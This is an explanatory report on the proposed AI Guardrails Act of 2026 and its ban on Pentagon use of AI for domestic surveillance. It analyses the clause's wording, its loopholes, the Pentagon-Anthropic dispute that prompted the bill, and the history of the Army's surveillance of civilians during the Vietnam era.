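# The AI Guardrails Act's ban on Pentagon use of AI for domestic mass surveillance

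## The bill and the dispute behind it

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, numbered S. 4113, is a bill in the U.S. Senate that would forbid the Department of Defense to use artificial intelligence for certain purposes, among them the surveillance of people inside the United States. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who worked as a CIA analyst and then as a Pentagon official before entering Congress, introduced it on 17 March 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services, where she has a seat. The bill is short, and most of its length goes to a waiver procedure for weapons. Its substance is three prohibitions:

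- The Department may not use AI to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon.
- It may not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", and it may never use AI solely to watch activity that the First Amendment or other law protects.
- It may not let autonomous weapons use lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

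Section 2(b)(2), the surveillance clause, bans domestic monitoring. The Secretary of Defense could waive the weapons ban for up to a year at a time by certifying to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon makes errors no more often than trained human operators do. The surveillance clause has no such waiver, which makes it look stricter, though much depends on the phrase "legal basis", which the bill does not define.

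S. 4113 has not advanced as a freestanding bill. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), showed no cosponsors. The trade publication MeriTalk found no House companion bill in March, and in late August the advocacy site Modern Action still listed the March referral as the latest action. The text matters mainly because Slotkin has tried to add it to a much larger law that Congress passes every year.

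### Why it appeared in March 2026

A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prompted the bill. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not let the military use its products for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two points still open in their talks. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The designation followed on 4 March, and Anthropic sued. Slotkin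 introduced her bill thirteen days after the designation. Two of its three bans cover the same uses as the limits Anthropic had wanted in its contract, while the nuclear ban has no counterpart there.

Some people who agreed with Anthropic on the substance still didn't want a company setting the limits. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) quotes a letter to congressional committees arguing that Americans "should not have to rely on a private company" to defend their constitutional rights, since that is Congress's job. The letter called on the committees to summon Hegseth and demand documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies.

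Slotkin made a similar argument on the day of Amodei's statement, when the Armed Services Committee questioned Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," she told him, according to the committee's transcript, *To Consider the Nominations of Mr. Mark R. Ditlevson* (2026). She blamed Congress, not the military, and asked her colleagues to address this in the annual defense bill. She then asked Ditlevson whether his office had any program for the mass surveillance of Americans. He said that to his knowledge it did not, and that the office wrote policy.

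Slotkin then asked whether Ditlevson could confirm that it is illegal for the Department, and for intelligence agencies in particular, to surveil American citizens for their views. He replied that he was not intimately familiar with the statutes and would defer to the Department's lawyers. "But it is the law, right?" Slotkin said, pointing to executive orders, the National Security Act of 1947 and the reforms that came out of Watergate.

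Within a few minutes, Slotkin had told the same witness that there was really no law and that the law was plain. The remarks are consistent if the first is about AI and the second about surveillance. Even about AI, the first is a little overstated. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service summary, lists a subtitle on artificial intelligence in the previous year's defense law, and the Pentagon has long had its own directive on autonomous weapons, though it can rewrite that directive. Slotkin seems to have meant that Congress had enacted hardly any binding limits on what the military may use AI for.

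"Congress is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI," Slotkin said in her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). She presented the limits as compatible with winning an AI race against China, and the bill opens by stating that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively.

*AI Guardrails Act* (2026), the one-page summary from Senator Slotkin's office, describes the surveillance clause more modestly than the press release headline about spying on Americans would suggest. It lists the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the National Security Act as laws that already protect people from profiling for their speech and from unreasonable searches. The Fourteenth is an odd inclusion because it binds the states; the Fifth guarantees equal protection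 against the federal government. According to the summary, the clause "reinforces these existing protections", which implies that much of what it would ban is already illegal.

### Who collects information inside the Pentagon

A limit on "the Department of Defense" may sound like a limit on soldiers. But the Department is also where the United States keeps much of its spying apparatus: nine of the eighteen organizations that make up the US intelligence community belong to it. Those with the most bearing on people at home are these:

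- **The military services.** The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force each have intelligence staff who study foreign forces. The services also have counterintelligence investigators, who look for spies, leakers and threats to troops and bases. Counterintelligence is the work most likely to turn inward, because a threat to a base in Texas will often be in Texas.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA).** It intercepts foreign communications on an enormous scale. Foreigners write to and telephone Americans, so the agency ends up holding Americans' messages too, which lawyers call incidental collection.
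- **The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).** It gathers and analyzes information about foreign militaries for commanders and policymakers.

Two other Pentagon agencies handle spy satellites and their images. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which received S. 4113, oversees the Department's intelligence work as well as its tanks and ships. In July 2026, it took up the nomination of a new director for the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs the satellites (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

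The bill does not name the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Customs and Border Protection, or the CIA, none of which is part of the Pentagon. The FBI belongs to the Department of Justice, the two immigration and border agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, and the CIA is independent. The surveillance clause would apply if an NSA analyst used an AI model to search the phone records of people in Ohio, but not if an FBI analyst used the same model on the same records. It also would not cover the Coast Guard in peacetime, when that armed service is part of Homeland Security. The clause does not govern what another department does with its own AI after the Pentagon gives it a file.

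This is a large gap for anyone worried about government surveillance in general, since the FBI and Homeland Security do far more of their work inside the country than the Pentagon does. The bill probably covers only the Pentagon partly because Slotkin sits on Armed Services, and a bill to restrain the FBI would ordinarily go to the Judiciary Committee. She also gave a reason of principle at the hearing, telling Ditlevson that the Department in particular ought to be looking at threats from abroad. In the press release she called the Pentagon "the first place to start".

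The bill uses the department's statutory name, the Department of Defense. Since September 2025 the administration has used "Department of War" under an executive order, but the Congressional Research Service describes that name as a secondary designation.

### The working vocabulary

Surveillance law has its own terms, which a hypothetical case can help explain. Suppose a woman in Detroit joins a demonstration outside an Army recruiting station with a phone in her pocket.

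She is an American citizen, which makes her a *US person*. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, along with certain US organizations. Most intelligence rules give US persons more protection than anyone else. A foreign student on a visa marching beside her is not a US person. The surveillance clause refers to people "in the United States" instead of US persons, so it would cover the student but apparently not an American living in Berlin.

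Her phone produces *metadata*, which is data about a communication or a device rather than what anyone said, such as which number she called, when, and from which part of the city. A month of metadata will usually show where she sleeps and whom she called after the march.

A weather app may pass a user's location to a data broker, who sells it. The location data is then *commercially available information*, which both advertisers and government agencies can buy. One of the more contested questions in this field is whether an agency needs the same legal authority to buy this data as it does to demand it from a phone company.

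An Army counterintelligence unit that wanted to open a file on her would generally need a *predicate*, meaning documented facts or a specific grant of authority that justifies investigating her in particular. A credible report that she planned to set fire to the station would qualify, but her presence at a peaceful protest would not.

The NSA may already hold an email she wrote to a cousin overseas, because the cousin's account was the agency's target. If an analyst types her name into the database and reads the results, that is a *query*, a search of data the government already has. The distinction between a query and collection matters because the rules on collection depend on whom the agency was targeting when it gathered the email, and it wasn't targeting her.

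The last term is *large language model*, an AI system, such as Claude, that is trained on vast amounts of text and can read, summarize, draw inferences from and write about material in no fixed format. Computers have been able to search for a name or match a phone number for decades, but they couldn't read. An agency might hold a million messages and know very little about the people who wrote them, because it didn't have enough staff to read them all. Language models remove most of that constraint. A model can go through the Detroit woman's posts, purchased location history and old emails, write a profile of her, and then do the same for everyone else at the march. The bill's ban applies to "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, so it covers more than language models, but they are the main reason the issue became urgent when it did.

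### Two ways into law

To become law on its own, S. 4113 would need approval from the Armed Services Committee and then the full Senate, where opponents can usually block a bill unless sixty senators vote to end debate. The House would then have to pass identical text, and the president would have to sign it or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. Most bills never leave committee, and this one lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It was never likely to become law, because its sponsor is in the minority party, it has no cosponsors, and it is aimed at the practices of a sitting administration.

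The other way to enact the ban is through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorizes spending for the Pentagon. Congress treats it as a bill it must pass by the end of each year. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reported in March that Senate Democrats saw the coming NDAA as the right place for AI limits. The NDAA is attractive because a president who dislikes one paragraph must veto the whole defense bill to stop it.

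Text can enter the NDAA at several points. The leaders of each chamber's Armed Services Committee and their staff first draft a "base text", and committee members then offer amendments at a meeting called a markup. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision at markup to keep humans in authority over lethal force. More amendments can come on the floor. Finally, negotiators from the House and Senate reconcile their two versions and can drop a provision that one chamber has passed, often without a public vote on it.

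In June Slotkin said that she expected her bill to be in the Senate's base text for fiscal 2027. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, since a controversial item would not have made it in. That is a fair description of how the committee works, but it comes from the bill's own sponsor and doesn't cover the House. The matter was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged Congress to put robust AI limits in the 2027 act. The Congressional Research Service, as MeriTalk noted, suggested that lawmakers could also wait for the federal courts to rule.

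Even if the bill became law, enforcement would remain a problem. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* what penalties personnel would face for breaking such a law. S. 4113 has none. His other criticisms in that article were about weapons, but this problem is probably worse for surveillance, because an autonomous strike leaves wreckage, while a person profiled by an Army analyst may never find out.

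Whichever way the clause became law, it would join many existing surveillance rules, and Slotkin's office describes it as reinforcement. To do more than restate those rules, it would have to ban something the Pentagon can lawfully do today. That might be Army analysts reading protesters' posts, an agency buying phone locations, or the NSA running a query on an American's name. In each case, the answer depends on what existing law already forbids and what the clause would add.

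## What the surveillance clause says, word by word

The surveillance clause is two sentences long. In the version before the U.S. Senate, the first bars the Department of Defense from using AI "for the monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people "or groups in the United States" unless it has "an individualized, articulable legal basis", and applies this ban to all data, "regardless of the origin". Under the second, the Department may "in no event" use AI "solely for the purpose of" monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting activity that the First Amendment protects, or the lawful exercise of other rights under the Constitution or federal law.

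So the first sentence's ban applies only when the Department lacks the right kind of legal basis. The second sentence's ban applies whatever the legal basis, but only when watching protected activity is the whole purpose. No court has interpreted either sentence, since the bill is not law. The best guides are the ordinary meaning of the words and how courts and agencies have treated similar wording.

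### The four verbs

The bill defines none of its four verbs. Monitoring ordinarily means watching someone or something over time, and tracking means following a person's or device's movements. Profiling means combining scattered facts about someone, usually to predict what they will do or categorize them. Targeting is harder to define because the Pentagon uses the word in several senses. An Air Force planner's target is something to strike, while an NSA analyst's is a person whose communications the agency sets out to collect. The Army, which buys online ads to find recruits, also uses the word as advertisers do. A court would probably favor the intelligence sense, since the other three verbs all concern information about people.

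The four verbs overlap a good deal. A program that follows a protest organizer's phone for a month, works out where she worships and puts her on a watch list has arguably done all four. The overlap makes the clause harder to evade, because an official who argues that an activity isn't "tracking" still has to explain why it isn't "monitoring".

Even so, some activities may fall outside all four. The clause does not mention collecting, storing or searching data, or identifying people. If a soldier photographs one face in a crowd and a facial-recognition program returns a name, it would be a stretch to call that single match monitoring or tracking, and a name alone is not much of a profile. The same doubt applies to a single NSA query on an American's name. A House amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June has a longer list in a passage on the risks of military AI, including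 "identification" and "predictive analytics" alongside monitoring, tracking and profiling.

The ban covers using AI "for" the monitoring of people in the United States, which suggests that the Department's purpose also counts. Suppose the NSA runs a model over a foreign arms dealer's messages, some of which went to a cousin in Ohio. The agency would argue that it used the model for monitoring the dealer, even though the model also processed the cousin's messages. A decent reply is that the drafters wrote out "for the purpose of" in the second sentence, which would have been unnecessary if "for" already meant purpose in the first. On that view, a system that in practice monitors people in the United States falls under the ban whatever its operators intended.

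### People and groups "in the United States"

The press release from Senator Slotkin's office says that AI "cannot be used to spy on the American people". The bill itself goes by location rather than citizenship, so the first sentence appears to cover a Russian intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington but not an American on holiday in Mexico. Other laws protect Americans abroad from some surveillance by their own government, but the first sentence would not add to those protections.

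A test based on location is awkward to apply to data. A student in Detroit might post about a march in May and fly home to Seoul in June, and an Army unit might run her posts through a model in July. The bill does not specify whether she has to be in the country when she writes the posts, when the Army obtains them, or when the model processes them. Often an analyst won't know where an account holder is, and the bill does not say whether to presume that person is in the country.

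The words "or groups" would presumably extend the clause to a church, a union, a militia or a group chat, and perhaps to a company. Slotkin's bill does not define "individual", while a rival bill from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) defines it as a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. The words "or groups" also mean that the Department could not escape the ban just by leaving out names, because a model that reports only that the crowd at a march is young and mostly from out of state has still profiled a group.

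### "Regardless of the origin of the data used"

Most surveillance law controls how the government obtains information. Police need a warrant to search a house, but once they lawfully hold a document they can generally read it as often as they like. This phrase instead applies later, when the Department uses the data.

*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), testimony for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists the main sources intelligence agencies use: social media, location data from brokers, and intercepted communications from telephone and internet companies. Different rules govern each source, but those differences would not matter under the clause. An Army unit that wanted to use AI to profile a man in Ohio would need a legal basis whether it had copied his public posts, bought his phone's location history or received a file from the FBI.

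But the phrase does not stop the Department from buying or keeping anything. An agency could buy a billion location records and store them for years, and the clause would apply only once the agency used AI on them to monitor people in the country. A lawyer could also concede that purchased data still requires a legal basis, then argue that the lawful purchase provides one. That reading would leave the phrase with almost no effect, and one contract covering a billion records is hardly individualized. Still, the phrase's effect depends heavily on what "legal basis" means.

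### An "individualized, articulable legal basis"

"Articulable" has a well-known history in American law. In 1963 a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in its window, about a dozen times. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them and a third man, patted them down and found two guns. He did not have enough evidence for an arrest when he stopped them, but the Supreme Court upheld the stop and the frisk in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). According to Justia's legal commentary *Detention Short of Arrest*, an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with reasonable inferences from them, would satisfy a neutral magistrate that a careful person would have suspected a crime and seen a need for both. This standard, called reasonable suspicion, requires more than a hunch but less than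 the probable cause police need for an arrest.

Slotkin's phrase resembles the *Terry* test, but it requires a "legal basis" where *Terry* requires facts. McFadden could point to the men's repeated returns to the same window. In everyday speech, government lawyers use "legal basis" to mean the statute, order or constitutional power that permits an action, so a lawyer can state one without knowing anything about the person under surveillance.

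This leaves room for at least three readings:

- **Suspicion.** The Department must have facts about a particular person that put them in a category it may lawfully investigate, such as a suspected spy or someone planning to attack a base. This is close to what intelligence officers mean by a predicate.
- **Court order.** The Department must have a warrant or similar order naming the person. Surveillance lawyers do use "individualized" this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act*, an analysis of a separate bill, contrasts individualized warrants with the broad yearly approvals behind some foreign-intelligence collection.
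- **Authority.** The Department must be able to name a law or order that allows the monitoring, and connect it to the person. The Army's general authority to protect its bases might then be enough for anyone whose phone came near one.

The court-order reading is the least likely, because the clause doesn't mention a judge, court or warrant, and Congress uses those words when it wants to require a court order. The choice between the other two readings is closer. The authority reading doesn't fit the word "individualized" well, since the power to protect a base is the same whoever walks past it. It also makes the clause nearly pointless, because a federal agency that acts without legal authority is already acting unlawfully. Courts try not to read statutes in ways that leave words without effect.

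On the other hand, the one-page summary from Senator Slotkin's office says the clause reinforces existing protections, and a government lawyer defending the authority reading would surely quote it. The same lawyer could claim to meet the "individualized" requirement with a form that lists each person's name beside the same citation. The suspicion reading fits the words better, but the bill doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

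The Department's own lawyers would interpret the phrase "legal basis" first, and perhaps nobody would review their answer. Guariglia testified that his organization has spent decades fighting secret government interpretations of national security statutes. The best-known example concerns the word "relevant", which is, if anything, a stricter term than "legal basis". In 2006 the government persuaded a secret court that the phone records of nearly all Americans were relevant to terrorism investigations. The public learned of this in 2013, and a federal appeals court rejected the interpretation in 2015.

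The drafters wrote "articulable" rather than "articulated", so an official must be able to state the basis but doesn't have to write it down beforehand or tell anybody. McFadden had to explain himself because prosecutors wanted to use the guns as evidence and the defense challenged the search in open court. An Army analyst who profiles a protester will rarely face a defense lawyer, because most profiles never lead to a trial.

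The clause requires an individualized basis for a group as well as for one person, but it is harder to see what that means for a group. One solution is to require a separate basis for every member. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, and they patted down the customers too. The Supreme Court held that a customer's presence in the tavern did not make him a suspect. If a court took the same approach here, the Department could hardly ever use AI on a crowd, because it would not have grounds against each person in it.

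The other solution is to treat the group as a single unit and require a basis specific to it. This works well for a militia whose leaders have agreed on a plan to rob an armory, but badly for a protest coalition of four thousand people, where three members who have talked about breaking a recruiting station's windows would expose all the others to surveillance. The clause could have either meaning, and the difference would be enormous for large protests.

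### "Solely", and the activities the Constitution protects

The second sentence of the clause applies even when the Department has a good legal basis. It has the same four verbs, but their object is activities instead of people. The First Amendment covers speech, worship, the press, peaceful assembly and petitions to the government. The "lawful exercise of other rights" could include owning a gun, voting or joining a union, and perhaps almost anything else that federal law gives people a right to do.

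Unlike the first sentence, the second sentence contains no words about place. For example, the first sentence would not protect an American living in Berlin who joins a demonstration outside the US embassy there, because she is not in the United States. The second sentence might, because the First Amendment still limits what her own government may do to her. However, a court could read the two sentences together and limit both to people in the United States.

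The word "solely" weakens the clause because surveillance rarely has only one purpose, and an official who wants a second one can usually find it. An Army unit reading posts about a march will say it needs to know whether the marchers plan to block a gate. Watching protected activity is then no longer its sole purpose, even if 99% of the posts it reads are ordinary political speech.

The Army has worked under similar wording before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Defines Legitimate and Questionable Intel Activities* (2006) quotes an Army rule that its procedure does not authorize collection on a US person "solely because of that person's lawful advocacy of measures opposed to Government policy". The same regulation lists gathering information on domestic groups with no connection to a foreign power or international terrorism among commonly reported questionable activities, so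 the rule evidently did not end the practice. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on military AI also has a "solely" test for profiling, a restriction MeriTalk describes as already reflected in Pentagon policy.

One reason to include the word is that threats often take the form of speech, as does much of the evidence for them. If a man posts a plan to shoot soldiers at a parade, the Army has to be able to read his other posts, including the political ones. A flat ban on using AI to monitor speech might prevent that. The drafters could have written "primarily" instead, which would have been harder to get around but would have led to more arguments about which of several purposes came first.

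How much "solely" matters depends on how the clause's first sentence is read. If "legal basis" requires suspicion of a particular person, that sentence already stops the Department from using AI to monitor ordinary protesters, whatever other purposes it claims. If general authority is enough, the first sentence gives protesters very little protection. They then have to rely on the second sentence, which an official can avoid by adding another purpose.

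### What counts as artificial intelligence

Both sentences apply only when the Department uses "artificial intelligence", the one term the bill defines. The bill takes its definition from a 2020 statute. In the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), AI is a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to produce options for information or action. The wording closely follows a definition that Aspen Digital reproduces from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies.

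Congress enacted this definition almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it does not mention generating text. It still seems to cover a language model that only summarizes someone's emails, because a summary written for an analyst is easily an option for information. A lawyer might argue that such a model makes no prediction, recommendation or decision, but the argument is weak. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, used the same definition and treated generative AI as a class of AI models.

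Ordinary database software is probably not AI under the statute, because it predicts nothing and builds no model. If an analyst asks for every record with a certain phone number, the program only displays the matching rows. Facial recognition almost certainly is AI, as is a statistical model that scores people by how likely they are to attend the next protest.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose an analyst writes a rule telling a database to flag any phone that comes within 200 meters of a base on three nights in a month. The flag looks like a recommendation, which suggests the system is AI, but a person wrote the rule and the computer formed no model. Whether the system counts as AI depends on how to read the statute's description of how AI systems work. The statute does not make clear whether that description is a requirement every system must meet or just an explanation.

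The clause is also unclear about software that only partly relies on AI. The 2023 order used the term "AI system" for any software that operates "in whole or in part using AI", but Slotkin's bill doesn't use that term. If a search platform finds records with a conventional database and ranks them with a language model, the Department could argue that the AI only ordered the results and didn't do the monitoring. Most courts would probably reject this argument if the ranking determines whom an analyst looks at, but a few more words in the bill could have ruled it out.

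The clause restricts AI as a tool for surveillance without banning the surveillance itself. An analyst can still use an ordinary database to track a person's phone to a church. The justification for singling out AI is the scale of surveillance it allows. That reasoning is sensible but limited, since the clause doesn't protect someone whom an analyst tracks without AI.

### What the text leaves out

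The one-page summary says the bill "clearly and explicitly" bans "domestic mass surveillance". Calling the ban explicit is strange, because the words "mass surveillance" do not appear anywhere in the bill. Their absence makes the clause broader in one respect than the summary suggests, since it would cover an AI profile of a single person. It also avoids a dispute over how many people must be surveilled for it to count as "mass" surveillance.

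The summary and the press release also go beyond the text in other ways. The summary refers to discrimination by race, religion, sex and disability. The clause doesn't mention discrimination, though a court might read a protection against it into "other rights". The press release promises safeguards across the "full AI lifecycle", starting with development and testing. The clause bans *using* AI to monitor people, so the Department could apparently build a system for profiling Americans and test it on invented data.

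The clause has no exceptions for force protection (the military's term for guarding its own people and bases), defending computer networks, or anything else. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Government Surveillance Reform Act has exceptions for imminent threats of death or serious injury, for consent, and for people already under a court order. Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI also has exceptions.

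The Secretary of Defense can waive only the ban on autonomous weapons. The lack of a waiver for the surveillance clause may give a Department that badly wants to act a perverse incentive to find that it has a "legal basis", and that finding could stay secret. A weapons waiver, by contrast, has to go to Congress within five days, in unclassified form, with the reasons for it.

The surveillance clause does not require the Department to report anything or to keep records of the legal basis it relied on. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the Senate's bills on military AI, notes that Slotkin's relies almost entirely on its three prohibitions, while other senators propose audit logs, incident records and continuing oversight. It calls Slotkin's approach narrower but possibly less disputed. S. 4113 also sets no penalties and gives people no right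 to sue if the Department breaks the rule. Courts seldom infer such a right when Congress has not written one, and people who suspect secret surveillance have often struggled to get courts to hear their cases.

### Too broad and too weak

Critics of S. 4113 have mostly called it weak. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State, told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" in the weapons ban is a loophole that could make the legislation meaningless. The same complaint could be made about "legal basis" in the surveillance clause. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the bill's exceptions strict, but said the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

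The Pentagon's reaction gives this view some support. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*, Newswav's repost of an article from The Independent. If the Department believes it already complies, it probably does not expect the clause to change much. Parnell's statement depends on what counts as mass surveillance, and no general federal statute defines the term.

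One can also argue that the clause is too broad. The Pentagon employs or supervises millions of people in the United States and has many ordinary reasons to pay attention to them. Software that looks for intruders on a military network has to monitor the network's users. A military hospital might use a model to identify patients at risk of suicide, which is profiling. Automated systems choose which eighteen-year-olds see the Army's recruiting ads. After a hurricane, National Guard units under federal command might fly drones with image-recognition software to find people on rooftops, with no individualized basis for suspecting them of anything.

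Defenders of the clause can explain some of these cases. Employees generally consent to monitoring when they log on to a military network, and a patient has a relationship with the hospital, so there is arguably an individual legal basis in each case. The families on the rooftops are harder to explain, because the Guard would have to rely on its general authority to help in disasters, and the suspicion reading rules out that kind of authority.

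Both objections depend on how strictly "legal basis" is read. A reading strict enough to protect people at a march may also ground the rescue drones, while one loose enough to let the drones fly would probably let the Army read the marchers' posts. A list of exceptions would solve much of this, because Congress could apply the strict reading everywhere else. But exceptions take time to negotiate, and each one is a potential loophole. Slotkin told NOTUS that she wanted limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial", and a vague phrase that each side can interpret differently is easier to get through a committee.

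### Four questions to ask of any case

For all its ambiguities, the clause can be broken down into a series of questions. The bill does not set them out, and a court might arrange them differently, but they are a fair reading of its two sentences:

1. Is the Department using AI?
2. Is it monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting someone in the United States?
3. Does it have an individualized, articulable legal basis?
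4. Is protected activity the sole purpose?

The clause applies only when the Department uses AI. Its first sentence forbids using AI to monitor someone in the country without an individualized basis. Its second sentence forbids using AI solely to monitor protected activity, even with such a basis and perhaps even when the person is abroad.

The woman in Detroit joined a demonstration outside an Army recruiting station. Suppose an Army unit uses a language model to read the marchers' public posts every morning and report on their plans. The unit is using AI to monitor a group in the United States. It has a general duty to protect the station, but no facts suggesting that she or the group intends any harm. On the suspicion reading, that duty isn't enough, and the first sentence bans the program. On the authority reading, the duty may be enough, and the second sentence would not stop the program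 either, because the unit can cite the station's safety as a purpose.

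## Army files on protesters and the rules that followed

During the Vietnam War, the Army spied on American civilians through a program called CONUS (continental United States) Intel. It had about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The scandal that ended the program led to many of the Pentagon's current rules on watching civilians. The program is a good test case for Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause because a language model could now do much of those agents' work.

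### What the Army collected

The Army wanted some of this information because presidents sent troops to put down riots in the 1960s, including in Detroit in 1967, and commanders wanted to know where they might have to go next. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* dates the program to 1965 and says it focused at first on preparing for civil disturbances. Senator Sam Ervin, the North Carolina Democrat who led the first Senate inquiry, thought it began earlier. His preface to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972) traces the Army's domestic intelligence work to 1940, with roots in the First World War.

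The files covered everyone from Unitarian congregations to the Weathermen, a radical group that planted bombs. Intelligence analysts at Fort Holabird, Maryland, compiled six volumes of "mug books", with a photograph, address, arrest record and list of associations in each entry. Army agents repeatedly infiltrated civilian groups, and some of their reports dealt with people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives.

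Nobody knew the full extent of the files, because almost every major Army unit in the country kept its own. A computer at Fort Hood, Texas, held records on about 2,050 organizations and 800 people. One headquarters in San Antonio reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards on "personalities of interest", which suggests that the commonly cited total of 100,000 Americans in the files is a minimum.

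Ervin did not think the officers had acted out of malice. Pentagon civilians had given them vague orders, each level of command had expanded them, and officers had applied what they knew of counterinsurgency abroad to demonstrators at home. The resulting files were of no practical use to commanders, and the Army's general counsel called them "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen".

### How the program came out

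Christopher Pyle, a captain who taught at the Army's intelligence school, learned about the files while touring Fort Holabird. He noticed a stack of computer punch cards about people, most of whom had done nothing more subversive than attend talks and church meetings, according to Common Dreams (2020). Pyle left the Army in July 1968 and offered an article to The New York Times, which declined it. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970.

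The Army first responded with a long, reassuring letter that satisfied most of the members of Congress who had complained. In *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (1974), Lawrence Baskir, Ervin's chief counsel, describes what happened next. The Army admitted to publishing a list of people active in past disturbances, but did not say that the list also described people who had never been in one. During a later inspection, the general counsel who had signed the letter found computers that he had told Congress did not exist.

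In December 1970 a former Army intelligence sergeant, John O'Brien, wrote that his unit in Illinois had also watched elected officials, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III. The secretary of the Army denied this after a three-day check. About two months later, the Army admitted that it had found a file on Stevenson.

A second Senate inquiry, led by Frank Church of Idaho, examined the intelligence agencies as a whole. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the Army had kept files on groups as different as the John Birch Society and the NAACP. It put part of the blame on Congress, for never defining the purpose of domestic intelligence by statute, and part on presidents, for ordering investigations of "subversion" without defining the word. It also found that an Army unit had broken the Communications Act of 1934 by intercepting domestic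 radio messages. But no statute plainly forbade Army agents from attending a meeting in a church hall and recording who was there.

After Defense Secretary Melvin Laird issued new restrictions on surveillance, Ervin asked his colleagues whether those were enough or whether Congress should turn them into law. He wanted a law, and his bill, S. 2318, would have made it a crime to use the armed forces to watch civilians' political activity. A Pentagon official testified in 1974 that the bill might infringe the military's own First Amendment rights. Baskir wrote that the staff knew of senior intelligence officers who considered the affair a passing "flap", after which they could resume the surveillance. Congress never passed the bill. Slotkin's clause returns to the question of whether Pentagon restrictions should be made law, but only for AI.

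### The Privacy Act's rule on political records

Congress did pass the Privacy Act of 1974, which Ervin sponsored in the Senate. One provision, 5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(7), forbids federal agencies to maintain any record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The Act defines "maintain" to include collecting, using and sharing, so an agency can break the rule just by gathering the record. The Act lets agencies exempt sensitive files from many of its requirements, but not from this one.

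An agency may still keep the record if a statute or the person concerned expressly authorizes it, or if the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The last exception matters most, and courts have read it broadly. In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), a case about a Michigan lawyer whom the FBI had investigated, a federal appeals court held that it also covered records relevant to an authorized intelligence investigation.

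Courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), an appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the editors of Antiwar.com because the FBI could not show that keeping it still served a law enforcement purpose. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. had ruled in 1996 that a record needs to be pertinent only when the agency collects it. The California court let the FBI keep another memo that mentioned the site in connection with security for a company's shareholder meeting, so a security purpose can be enough even when the record is about a protest.

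The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and information counts as a record only if it identifies someone. A page on a named organizer would qualify, but a model's report that a crowd was mostly students would not.

### The rules for intelligence units

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the basic charter of the intelligence agencies. It allows them to collect information about US persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general, and only in listed categories, such as foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and threats to safety. Inside the country, they must use the least intrusive techniques feasible, and agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

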